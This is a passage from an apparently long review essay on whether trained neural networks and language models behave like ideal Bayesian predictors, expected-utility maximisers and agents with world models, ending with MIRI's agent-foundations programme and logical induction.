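Grau-Moya and colleagues also tried to train networks towards Solomonoff's predictor, using the output of random programs. They wrote the programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps and kept up to 256 symbols of output. In theory, a large enough network trained on longer and longer programs would approach Solomonoff's predictor. This holds even if the programs aren't uniformly random, which is useful because a better way of sampling them produced 137 times as many interesting ones. All the networks did better than a bound calculated from the programs that had generated the data, and some of what they had learned carried over to other tasks. But the bound is loose and nobody can compute the ideal score, so we can't tell from this experiment how close the networks came to it.

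In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of different tasks in a network's training while keeping the total at about 128 million sequences. Each task was a hidden rule relating inputs to noisy outputs, which the network had to infer from examples in its input. With up to about 64 tasks, the network's error closely matched that of the exact Bayesian predictor, which averages over just the training tasks, and the network could not solve new ones. With many tasks, the network departed from that predictor and solved new tasks as well. For small models, the change came at about 2,900 tasks. Quadrupling the length of training left the learning curves similar, so the departure was not simply a result of stopping too early.

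The exact mixture over the training tasks still had the lowest possible training loss. A researcher relying only on the argument from loss would therefore have wrongly predicted that the network would fail on new tasks. When trained on many tasks, the network acted more like a Bayesian whose prior covers all possible rules of this kind. One can still call that behaviour Bayesian, but only by choosing a prior to fit it, so the account no longer follows from the training data alone.

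### Predicting behaviour that nobody trained

In the most demanding of these comparisons, Feder and Urbanke (*Learning Source Structure*, October 2026) trained transformers with up to 26 million weights on artificial sources and used the exact Bayesian predictor to calculate how the transformers should behave in new situations.

In one set of sources, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of hidden values that changed independently of each other. The code linking symbols to pairs differed in every sequence, so a predictor had to infer it each time. After 1,024 tokens, an exact Bayesian predictor given the pair structure but not the code had a loss 0.038 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the full source. An exact Bayesian predictor without the pair structure had an excess loss of 0.124. Two-layer transformers had excess losses of 0.134 and 0.143 in two runs, so they had apparently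 not learned the structure. Eight-layer transformers with more training had an excess loss of 0.040. Small differences in loss can therefore show whether a network has learned a particular pattern.

In a further test, transformers trained with one fixed code for 64 symbols received scrambled symbols. An exact Bayesian predictor that relies on the old code never recovers, however much data it sees, because it considers only hypotheses in which the two values change independently. For one kind of source, the predicted permanent extra loss is 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the extra loss was close to this for both the exact predictor (2.299 bits) and the transformer (2.309 bits).

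A further test concerned copying, where a predictor raises the probability that a repeated symbol will be followed by whatever followed it the first time. In one case where this should help, the exact Bayesian predictor gained 0.262 bits per token from using the order of the symbols, and the transformer gained 0.263. In cases where order carries no information, trying to use it made both predict worse. Feder and Urbanke also replaced one or both of the hidden processes partway through a sequence. Replacing both added 0.350 bits of loss, close to the 0.345 bits expected from doubling the extra loss for one replacement. They point out that this is weaker evidence, because any predictor that treats the two processes separately and in the same way would show the same doubling.

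The account's predictions match these results well, and they are derived from the training distribution rather than from studying the trained network. But the researchers wrote the sources themselves, and the sources had at most 64 symbols. The researchers suggest that the account should also apply to language models. For instance, wrong assumptions about unfamiliar text should keep making a model's predictions worse, however long the prompt is. They expect the correspondence between trained networks and ideal prediction to break down if the training data do not come from a stable set of sources.

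### How much a small gap can hide

Even the best of these networks only approximate the Bayesian answer. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) asked which of the ideal guarantees still hold when a predictor's training loss is slightly above the minimum.

If a predictor's loss exceeds the mixture's by η bits per sequence, its total squared prediction error, averaged over the training sources, rises by at most 0.7η. But for a single rare source, the extra error can be as large as η divided by the source's prior weight, up to a constant factor.

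Suppose a source of binary sequences has a prior weight of one in a million. The exact mixture has at most about 20 bits of excess loss on it. If the predictor is changed to guess 10,000 symbols at random after an opening that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in training, its average loss per sequence rises by at most 0.01 bits. But when the rare source produces that opening, the changed predictor does no better than chance on the next 10,000 symbols.

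The theorem shows that a low loss permits such predictors, but it doesn't show that gradient descent tends to produce them. A nearly perfect average loss therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a rare situation, and the bound of 10 bits for a source of weight 2⁻¹⁰ is guaranteed only for the exact mixture, not for a network that nearly matches it. Li and Teng show that developers can improve the guarantee for a rare but important kind of source by giving it a larger share of the training data.

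### Are large language models Bayesian?

Nobody can compute the exact Bayesian answer for ordinary text, so researchers test large models indirectly, for example by measuring how well they compress data. A good predictor is a good compressor, because a symbol with a predicted probability of p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to store. Genewein and colleagues report that Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained only on text, compressed images to 48.0% of their original size and speech recordings to 21.0%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the same images to 61.7%, and FLAC, a format designed for audio, compressed the recordings to 30.3%. A transformer with 3.2 million weights, also trained on text, made the images more than twice as large.

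The big model must have adapted to the images and recordings from its input alone, which is what one would expect of a very general mixture. Still, beating PNG is a long way from matching Solomonoff. (If we count the model as part of the compressed file, the result is about 140 times the size of the original gigabyte.)

A more direct test checks for the martingale property, which any Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Tosses that a predictor generates itself contain no information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change its predictions. For example, after three heads, the mixture of two coins gives another head a probability of 0.841. If the mixture generates the fourth toss itself, it generates heads with probability 0.841, and its next probability of heads is then 0.865. Otherwise it generates tails, and its next probability of heads is 0.715.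 The average is 0.841 × 0.865 + 0.159 × 0.715 = 0.841, the same as before the toss.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this question on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, they gave the models 50 tosses of a simulated coin, had them generate more, and compared the results with the range expected from a Bayesian predictor. When the models generated 25 further tosses, most stayed within the range, though GPT-4 often did not. With 100 further tosses, the models drifted outside it more often. In an experiment with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases.

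Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the right rate as the number of examples grew. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few examples. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. To show why this matters, they imagined a drug company that uses a language model to fill in the missing results of a half-finished trial. The model's conclusion could depend on the order in which it filled in the patients' results.

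All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the tasks were small and artificial. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also trained on instructions after pre-training, which may be why they did worse than GPT-3 on the coins. The derivation of the Bayesian answer applies only to training that minimises prediction loss.

Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the lowest possible loss, so the failures show how far a real model is from the ideal. That is correct, but it makes the account hard to refute unless someone specifies how large a gap would count against it.

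Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measure the gap in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. If the order of the examples is irrelevant, a model whose predictions change when they are shuffled can't be exactly Bayesian. They prove that the expected extra loss, in bits, from using one arbitrary order equals the extra loss of the model's average prediction over all orders, plus an amount that is zero only if the order makes no difference. After 256 tosses of a simulated coin, the losses of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, were just 0.020 and 0.011 bits higher than those of the exact Bayesian predictions. (For this comparison, they mixed a small share of uniform guessing into the models' predictions.) On a harder task, continuing a list of number pairs related by a noisy linear rule, the gap for the smaller model was 0.388 bits after 25 pairs and 0.131 after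 100.

A close match after 256 tosses proves little, because by then almost any sensible method gives nearly the same answer. Short inputs are more informative, since a predictor that uses only the frequencies so far gives no probability to a symbol it hasn't seen. Averaged over orders, the Qwen predictions gave unseen symbols some probability and stayed within 0.2 bits of the Bayesian predictions. These results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues, because a model can be close to Bayesian in its next prediction and still drift when it generates a hundred in a row, as each prediction builds on earlier small errors. The Bayesian account may be good enough for predicting a model's next output, but it is a poor guide to long sequences generated from the model's own output.

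Researchers have since adapted the martingale test to other settings. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies it to written reasoning. A Bayesian's change of mind should depend on new evidence, so the starting belief should not predict the direction of the change. The score measures how well it does predict that direction. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) applies the test to transformers that use earlier experience in their input to learn which actions to choose. The test requires a model that can generate its own future data. Existing models of this kind could not, so the paper introduces variants that can.

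### Bayesian answers without Bayesian steps

All the tests so far compare outputs, so they don't show which algorithm the network uses. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. After h heads in n tosses, the exact Bayesian probability that the next toss is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). A program can compute this fraction from the two counts, without listing hypotheses or updating their weights. In Marr's terms, it performs the same task as a Bayesian mixture but uses a different algorithm.

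Feder and Urbanke accept that matching losses do not establish that their transformers compute a Bayesian posterior (the updated weights of the hypotheses). They propose that attention might collect the relevant counts and the blocks of neurons might turn them into a forecast, as the formula above does. There is some evidence of such computation in LSTMs trained on coin tosses. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mikulik and colleagues matched the networks' internal states to those of an exact predictor that counts heads and tails.

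Suppose a source moves between three hidden states and prints a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols assigns a probability to each state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so we can plot them as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule. For a process called Mess3, the points the observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

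In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict the symbols of this process. They recorded its final residual stream for every input and looked for a linear projection from these activations to points in the triangle. The projected points closely resembled the predicted fractal, although the network was trained only on symbols, not on the hidden states. The match was better when the network's loss was lower.

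Any perfect predictor of this process must encode the information in these beliefs, because the best possible predictions depend on it. The transformer's arrangement of them is surprisingly simple. A linear projection is also much more restricted than the flexible maps that can find any algorithm in any network. But, as with the neuron that is active at "blue", only an intervention, such as replacing the belief for one sequence with the belief for another, could show that the network uses this information.

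A transformer also may not follow Bayes' rule step by step, because each Bayesian update starts from the result of the last one, whereas attention processes all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention can carry out a restricted form of the update within the triangle, and derives the layout of the activations from that restriction. If this is right, the ideal theory explains the network's steps only when combined with the limits of the architecture.

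Nobody can list the hidden states behind ordinary text, so researchers studying large language models have to propose them. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats them as concepts that the model infers from its input. It proposes a single Bayesian account of both in-context learning and activation steering, in which researchers change a model's activations to shift its output. Researchers can test this kind of account by intervening on the model as well as by predicting its behavior.

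## Ideal choice and world models in trained agents

A perfect predictor still needs a rule for deciding what to do. The standard ideal is to maximise expected utility. An agent assigns each outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. If a trained system's choices were coherent, meaning that they all maximised expected utility for the same set of utilities, we could use those utilities and the outcomes' probabilities to predict its choices in untested situations.

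### Four conditions and a money pump

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The conditions, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses to test language models, apply to lotteries, in which every outcome has a known probability:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
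- Transitivity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it also prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- Independence: if it prefers L to M, it also prefers a coin toss between L and N to a coin toss between M and N.

Suppose an agent likes a holiday in Rome best, then Oslo, then staying at home. We can give Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. By continuity, the agent finds some lottery between Rome and home as good as Oslo. If that lottery gives a 60% chance of Rome, Oslo has a utility of 0.6. By independence, we can replace Oslo with this lottery inside any other lottery, so a coin toss between Oslo and home is as good as a 30% chance of Rome, with home otherwise. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of Rome, which is its expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.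 In Marr's terms, the theorem describes the task but doesn't specify the algorithm, so the agent need not calculate anything.

An agent that breaks these conditions can lose money. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one dollar to swap what it has for something it likes better. Starting with A, it pays a dollar for C, another for B and a third to get A back. It now has A again and three dollars less, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump.

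### AIXI, and the world it is not part of

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined around 2000, gets them from Solomonoff's universal predictor. Each hypothesis is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The agent then plans over a fixed number of steps:

action = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (total reward) × Σ 2^(−length of q)

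Each "max" is a choice of action, and the sum after it covers everything the agent might observe next. The last sum covers every program q that reproduces the past and would produce those observations.

For example, suppose only two programs fit the past, with lengths of 10 and 12 bits. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Under both programs, pressing a left button gives a reward of 1. Pressing a right button gives 0 under the shorter program and 3 under the longer one. With one press remaining, AIXI presses left, because the right button's expected reward is only 0.6. With ten presses remaining, always pressing left earns 10. Trying the right button first and then using whichever is better earns an average of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 9 = 13.2, so AIXI explores even though it has no explicit rule for exploring.

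AIXI is uncomputable, like the predictor inside it. All its hypotheses treat its actions as coming from outside the world, so it can't consider that pressing a button might damage the computer it runs on. These hypotheses are also all computable, but a second AIXI is not, so neither has a correct hypothesis about the other. The guarantee for a Bayesian mixture therefore doesn't apply, because it requires the correct hypothesis to be in the mixture.

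In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans and colleagues define agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, and so treat themselves as an uncertain part of the world. They prove that there is a universal predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can consult. Agents built on it can predict each other consistently, with each taking into account that the other is predicting it. This fills a gap in the definition of an ideal agent, but it doesn't make the ideal any more like a network that someone could train.

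### Does capability bring coherence?

The money pump suggests that training should remove circular preferences, because wasting resources makes a system worse at almost any task. By this argument, a very capable system should end up choosing like an expected-utility maximiser.

Shah objects in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that this conclusion doesn't rule out any behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history above all others. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards twitching. Even the agent in the money pump is coherent if it values going round the circle, since its three dollars then buy something it wants.

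This is a serious problem for predicting behaviour, because an account that fits every possible behaviour can't tell us which one to expect. The usual remedy is to restrict what utilities can depend on, for example to the goods and money the agent ends up with. The money-pumped agent then counts as incoherent again. But the researcher has to add this restriction, because it doesn't follow from the theorem.

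A reply on the forum LessWrong, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts the objection's logic but maintains that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One possible connection is simplicity. A utility function made to fit an arbitrary history has to be about as long as the history, whereas "win the game" is short and also applies to games nobody has played. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker claim than the original argument, namely that there is a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour even if systems never become fully coherent.

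Critics also deny that an agent must meet all four conditions to avoid losses. Take an agent that has no preference between a ticket to Rome and a ticket to Oslo, and still has none if choosing Rome means losing a dollar. It might swap Rome for Oslo, then swap back and lose the dollar. But it can avoid this loss, while its preferences remain incomplete, by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. Defenders answer that the critics define "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that the theorems still link particular ways of avoiding losses to particular kinds of coherence. They are right about the link, but in giving this answer they concede that avoiding losses doesn't by itself require completeness.

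The philosopher Adam Bales also concludes that the argument from exploitation fails. A system only needs to avoid the exploitation it actually encounters. A sales program that never trades twice with the same customer could have circular preferences for years and lose little money. Researchers therefore need to measure whether trained systems are coherent.

### Utilities fitted to language models

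In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary language models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They described two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked the model which it would prefer. They asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers.

They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around its own mean μ, with its own variance σ². The language model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

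P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, these models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities barely changed when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them, relabelled the options or placed them after long software logs. Utilities also fit the choices of later models well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven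 models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

Pooling the two orders can hide a habit of choosing by position, though. If a model always answers "A", it picks each outcome half the time, and the fit wrongly shows indifference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found such a habit when the two investment portfolios on offer were identical, where it does no harm. In these financial choices, transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 to 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models. The models did worst on the condition that adding a third option should not change how they choose between the first two.

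In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for inconsistency that random noise can't explain. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between the items in every pair from sets of 50, using four wordings and both orders. If a model has a single ranking with equally strong noise for every item, then picking A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time implies picking A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than noise allows, even within a single wording and order.

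Unequal noise can also break the rule, and Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows for such noise. But the formula can't produce a cycle of majority choices, because the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time. GPT-OSS 20B did show such a cycle. When asked whom a runaway car should kill, it mostly chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model contains several consistent rankings and uses a different one each time. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking, though a single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks. The models tested were fairly small, so the results don't contradict the finding that cycles are rare in large models.

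### More of a good thing

A list of utilities is most useful if it also covers outcomes outside the original list. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote seven versions of each, with steadily more of whatever made it desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, asking the model to choose 20 times for each pair. As the outcome improves, the model should never choose it less often.

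| Model | Prefers the better version when comparing two directly | Share of seven-step series with no drop |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, without reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% |
| Average of all configurations | 97.3% | 59.5% |

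The models could nearly always tell which version was better, yet this knowledge didn't carry over reliably to other comparisons. Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering helped a great deal. Size did not help consistently, as the mini version did better than the full one. (Developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes size hard to isolate.)

The test is strict, because even a fall from 10 choices in 20 to 9 counts as a failure. Many of the failures must be small, since a curve that only rises fitted the data well on average, with an R² of 0.93. A flat curve also passes, and those of Opus 4.6 were notably flat, so its high score may partly reflect indifference to the improvements. The results suggest that a utility function approximates these models' behaviour well but does not describe it exactly.

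The description also depends on the kind of question. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short answers and in long ones. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models judge a user's preferences in dollars. If a model judges that the user would pay 300 dollars for one flight and 200 for another, it should also judge that the user would be indifferent between them if the first cost 100 dollars more. Asking about the value of each option and asking about the price difference gave persistently different answers. These judgments are about a user's preferences, so they don't show that the models' own preferences are incoherent, but software that relies on them is subject to the same inconsistency.

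Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's utilities affect anything besides its choices. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version and low in the other. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the high-utility version 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the prompt urged the model to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. So the models could write better, but the prospect of an outcome they had chosen did not lead them to. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model is motivated by what it chooses. For now, fitted utilities are a fairly compact way to predict a model's answers when it is asked which outcomes it prefers.

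### What a capable agent must have learned

Another approach starts from what an agent can do, without assuming its preferences are coherent. If an agent can reach many different goals, perhaps it must have learned how its environment works. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" has several meanings, including video generators and learned simulators. Here it means an internal representation of how the environment changes and responds to actions.

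Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem of this kind. Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can see which state it is in. The probability P that a given action leads from one state to another never changes, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal made of up to n steps and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of every P, with an error of at most

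√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. We give an agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: over ten presses, the door must open at most r times, or it must open more than r times. Each option requires a different first action, so the agent's first move shows which one it is aiming for. If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. An optimal agent therefore aims for "more than r" when r is 6 and "at most r" when r is 7. We can infer from this switch alone that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. A suboptimal agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

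With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.07. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare events. An agent that pursues only immediate goals may have no world model at all, because it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

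Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that agents can't fully see and, provided δ is below one half, to agents that act partly at random. It also shows that far fewer goals are enough for the theorem to hold.

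This is one of the few results about trained agents that pass the test of derivation, since the world model follows from the agent's competence, whatever its architecture or training. But the theorem doesn't establish where the information is in the network, or whether the agent uses it to plan. It would also apply to a huge table that lists the right action for every goal and history.

### A taxi driver with a bad map

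Some good predictors appear to have no such model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Given an origin, a destination and the turns so far, each transformer predicted the next turn. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal, and the transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys.

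Legal turns are weak evidence of a world model, however. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Columns are rarely full, so a program that picks them at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They therefore used a stricter test, which checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and one trained on random routes scored 0.50.

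The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-route network's directions. The map contained streets with impossible orientations and nonexistent flyovers. Adding random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate gave a far better map, so occasional slips could not explain the result. When the researchers forced the shortest-route network to detour from its chosen path at 1% of turns, only about two thirds of its routes remained valid.

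Some of the same researchers later trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions well, but when it was trained further to output the forces on them, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. Positions can be predicted without calculating forces, for example by using Kepler's ellipses, which makes this result less surprising.

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found an accurate map inside the taxi network trained on random routes. They could read the current intersection from the network's activations. When they changed the activations to place the taxi next to its destination, the network finished the journey from there. This worked for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. A separate set of activations recorded the direction of the destination. Removing these activations left the turns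 legal but made distant destinations very hard to reach.

The errors came from how the network stores the map. It represents about 4,500 intersections in 1,600 dimensions, so their patterns overlap. The signal for the current intersection weakens late in a ride that is still far from its destination, a situation that rarely occurs in training, and the pattern for another intersection can take over. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Removing the interference cut the probability of illegal turns by between 63% and 90%, depending on the kind of failure. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair the network had located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed the test of continuations.

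None of these experiments contradicts the theorem. The orbit network takes no actions. The taxi network accepts only one kind of goal, a destination, and it isn't competent enough. A street either leads to the next intersection or doesn't, so P is 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero. The choices of a taxi agent that met the theorem's conditions would therefore reveal the whole map exactly. The reconstructed map contains false streets, so this network doesn't meet those conditions.

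The theorem concerns what an agent's choices reveal, but a network can contain more. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can underestimate the knowledge of an agent that plans badly, and the random-route network is a good example. The shortest-route network handled detours much worse, and an accurate map in the random-route network doesn't show that the shortest-route network has one.

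## Whether theories of ideal reasoners should be expected to fit practical systems

Trained networks match the ideal theories of prediction and choice in some respects and depart from them in others. Before most of the measurements that show this were made, safety researchers were already arguing about whether to expect a match. They argued mainly about a research programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that tried to describe good reasoning completely and from principles, so that whoever built an advanced AI system would know what they were doing.

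### What MIRI wanted to understand

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, called the central part of this programme "highly reliable agent design". They argued that to trust a system in situations where it hasn't been tested, developers need to know exactly what problem it has to solve and why the system can be expected to solve it. In their view, research on why a system works would have to wait until advanced systems existed, but research on the problem could start at once.

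Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and a chess move does not. In 1950, Shannon described an idealized solution as a search through the tree of all possible moves. Nobody can build the whole tree, but without the concept of a full tree, it would be hard to explain why any practical shortcut should work.

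They listed four topics: how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, which AIXI cannot do; ideal procedures for making decisions; reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself; and logical uncertainty, where MIRI got its best-known technical result.

### Betting on mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. Suppose a computer is about to print 1 if the 87,653rd digit of π is odd, and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows the program can predict the output without further observations, but needs time to calculate it. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. In formal logic, every statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies every true statement about the digits of π. An ideal Bayesian must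 therefore be as sure of the correct digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that has not yet worked everything out. Each day, the reasoner gives every statement in a formal language a probability, expressed as a price between $0 and $1. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds newly proved theorems to a list.

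Traders bet against these prices. A trader is a program that reads the history of prices, including today's, and calculates how many shares to buy or sell. Its running time can increase with the day number n, but only as a polynomial such as n² or n⁵, not as 2ⁿ.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than five dollars, and it gains 50 cents every day after that. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market. Their definition uses the value of the trader's holdings on every day, under every assignment of truth values compatible with the theorems proved by that day. The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

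A trader can profit without knowing which statements are true. If a statement costs 70 cents and its negation costs 20, the trader can buy both for 90 cents, and one of them must be worth a dollar.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such list of theorems. Their algorithm runs through the possible traders, adding one each day, and gives them budgets that they cannot overspend. It combines their orders into one large trader, giving exponentially less weight to later traders and bigger budgets, so the combined trader can never lose more than two dollars in total. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. The algorithm then searches for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true, and uses them for the day.

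Such prices exist because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. Consider the statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and its shares are worth a dollar; otherwise it is false and they are worth nothing. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. But because its orders must vary continuously, there is a price between buying and selling at which it does neither, and the algorithm can choose that price. A logical inductor can therefore assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction.

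### What follows from the criterion, and what does not

The requirement that no efficient trader can exploit the market has many consequences. For instance, the price of every statement must converge, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

Prices also rise before proofs are found. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each n, consider the statement that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. These statements are quick to write down, but the nth one may take millions of days to prove. If their prices kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, gain at least 10 cents and repeat. It would never risk more than a dollar at a time, and its profits would grow without limit. So for all large enough n, the nth statement must cost at least 90 cents by day n, long before its proof appears.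 The same argument works for any price below a dollar.

Similarly, if no method of comparable speed can predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues collected properties that philosophers and mathematicians wanted in a reasoner of this kind. They required only that a computer can calculate the probabilities and that no efficient trader can exploit them, then derived ten other properties from these two.

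The algorithm is not meant for practical use. To enforce the budgets, it must consider every assignment of truth values compatible with the theorems proved so far, and a hundred undecided statements can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) such assignments. It also has no way to focus on the questions that matter for a decision.

No program can compute how long to wait for good prices, either. Suppose one could compute, for any statement and any price below a dollar, a deadline after which the statement, if provable, would always cost more than that price. We could then decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price is ever too low after a deadline. We would always find one or the other, because the price of an unprovable statement never converges to a dollar. But no program can decide provability in general, so no program can compute these deadlines.

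The criterion also allows any behaviour over a finite period. A logical inductor remains one even if somebody replaces its prices for the first trillion days with nonsense. No finite record of a network's answers could therefore show whether the network is a logical inductor, and the theory alone predicts nothing about what a particular network will answer next. On the four tests, logical induction does very well at derivation, but it derives the behaviour of an ideal reasoner.

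Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to Solomonoff's predictor. Both are impractical, but Solomonoff's predictor follows the same basic recipe as many useful statistical methods, which is to consult many predictors, reward accuracy and penalise complexity. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical induction would lead to a similar recipe for reasoning about mathematics and programs.

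### Dewey's doubts and Soares's reply

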